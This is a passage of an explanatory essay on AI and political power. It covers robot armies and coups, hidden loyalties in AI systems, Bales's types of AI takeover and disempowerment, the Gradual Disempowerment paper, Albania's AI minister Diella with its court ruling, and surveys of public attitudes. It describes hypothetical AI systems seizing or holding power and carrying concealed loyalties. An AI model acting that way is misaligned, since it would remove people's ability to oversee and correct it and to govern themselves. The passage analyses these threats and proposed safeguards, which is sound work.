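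Machine enforcement could also protect people. If engineers made the software refuse illegal orders, all 100 robots would refuse, whereas 100 soldiers could not be expected to do the same. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules of this kind, along with independent tests for hidden loyalties. They also want armies to buy their systems from several suppliers and to let no single person direct enough of them to stage a coup. These measures would build a check into machine enforcement, but whether it survived would depend on who could change the software. A court would have to be able to stop a president from changing it.

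This argument is about future systems. The April 2025 paper described the capabilities required as far beyond those of the time, and it made no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power this way. The argument also concerns machines that serve a human master, so it gives no reason to fear machines without one.

### Losing control without a coup

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes people using AI to seize power from AI systems seizing it themselves. He separates three possible meanings of "disempowerment" in the second case.

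- *Domination* means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach has power over her team, but she does not dominate players who have agreed to it and benefit from it.
- *Incapacitation* means that people lose the ability to build a good life, for example by finding food, shelter and friends.
- *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

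These can occur separately. Sparrow's objection to a friendly superintelligence is about domination, and would hold even if people were neither hungry nor lonely. A dictator with an army of obedient robots would dominate everyone else, and might incapacitate them as well. But humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because one human being would still be making the decisions. Dictators and machine rulers may therefore require different safeguards. For example, an off switch in a president's office would help against a machine ruler but not against a dictatorial president.

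Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI systems to have immense power, and that the case for expecting them to have it is speculative.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper that Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues published in January 2025, argues that people could lose control even if no machine or person tries to take it. According to the paper, governments, companies and cultures serve people fairly well partly because those institutions depend on them. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, a company needs workers and customers, and a newspaper needs readers. If AI fills more of these roles, each institution has less reason to serve people.

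A government that depends on taxes from wages has to keep its people healthy, educated and willing to work. If most of its income came from companies run by AI, it could neglect them and lose very little, as some states that live on oil already do. The companies could then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and any country or firm that kept slower humans in charge would fall behind its competitors. Elections might continue but have less and less effect on how the country is run.

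Oil is only a partial analogy, and not always a discouraging one. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and has remained one. People could also own shares in the AI companies, or vote for a government that taxed the companies and distributed the money. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues would reply that owners and voters keep these rights only as long as courts and police enforce them, and that courts and police may come to depend on AI too. That is possible, but their argument rests on reasoning and historical comparison, and nobody has yet measured a loss of human control across a whole country. The fall in Chinese police hiring is a small example of a state needing fewer people.

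Their account makes it hard to distinguish a machine that serves from one that rules. Every system could be working for some ministry or company, yet people still lose control because nobody can steer all the systems together and anyone who stops using them falls behind. The founders of the carpenter's city at least decided to hand over power, but in this account nobody makes that decision, so the residents never get a chance to refuse.

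### Albania's AI minister

Albania has made the best-known attempt to give a machine public office. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system with the face and voice of an actress in traditional dress, as a minister. Diella had started that year as a virtual assistant that helped people obtain documents on a government website. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama said it would manage and award all public tenders and make them "100 per cent" free of corruption, but the government had given no details of how people would supervise it.

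His case for Diella is the simplest form of the hopeful view of machine enforcement. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes him as saying that technology has no friends, does not accept coffee and is not afraid of reprisals. He said that Albania is a country of cousins, which makes fair dealing difficult.

Diella has no legal powers of its own. The presidential decrees of September 2025 made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister". Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out those provisions. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports that the court found Diella to be a platform without legal personality and not a member of the cabinet. The court described it as a tool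 for processing data faster, especially in public procurement. Using such a tool cannot create or transfer public authority, and the official who holds that authority remains responsible for what the system does.

The court also required any public body that uses AI to have a clear legal basis, human oversight, and the ability to suspend the system if someone may have tampered with its data, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). But it did not decide whether the arrangement was constitutional, because it found it had no jurisdiction to do so on the grounds the opposition had chosen, as ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* explains. Two judges disagreed and would have struck the provisions out. The decrees stand for now, and Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren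 virtuale “Diella”* (2026) reports that Diella's appointment and operation remain in force.

Diella, Albania's AI minister, may have no friends or relatives to favor, but the people who built it might. A state agency developed it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, as Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. By September 2026 that agency was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegations do not show that anyone tampered with Diella, but they illustrate why a machine's lack of personal ties is a poor guarantee against corruption when nobody outside the government can inspect it.

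Albania therefore has a machine with the title of minister that makes no legally binding decisions. Australia came closer to machine government with Robodebt, which could raise a debt against someone without any official looking at their case. The offices that send out bills, benefits and fines are probably a better guide than cabinets to how far machine government has advanced.

### What people want machines to decide

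Public support depends heavily on the question asked. In 2021 IE University in Spain published a survey that asked 2,769 people in eleven countries whether they would replace some members of their national parliament with an AI that had access to their data. Fifty-one per cent of Europeans and 75 per cent of Chinese respondents were in favour, while 60 per cent of Americans were against. Some of those in favour may have been expressing their opinion of politicians more than of AI.

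In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 American adults what role AI should play in particular tasks. About six in ten said it should play no role in deciding how to govern the country. But about seven in ten accepted at least a small role for it in searching for fraud in government benefits claims, the kind of work that went wrong in Australia and the Netherlands.
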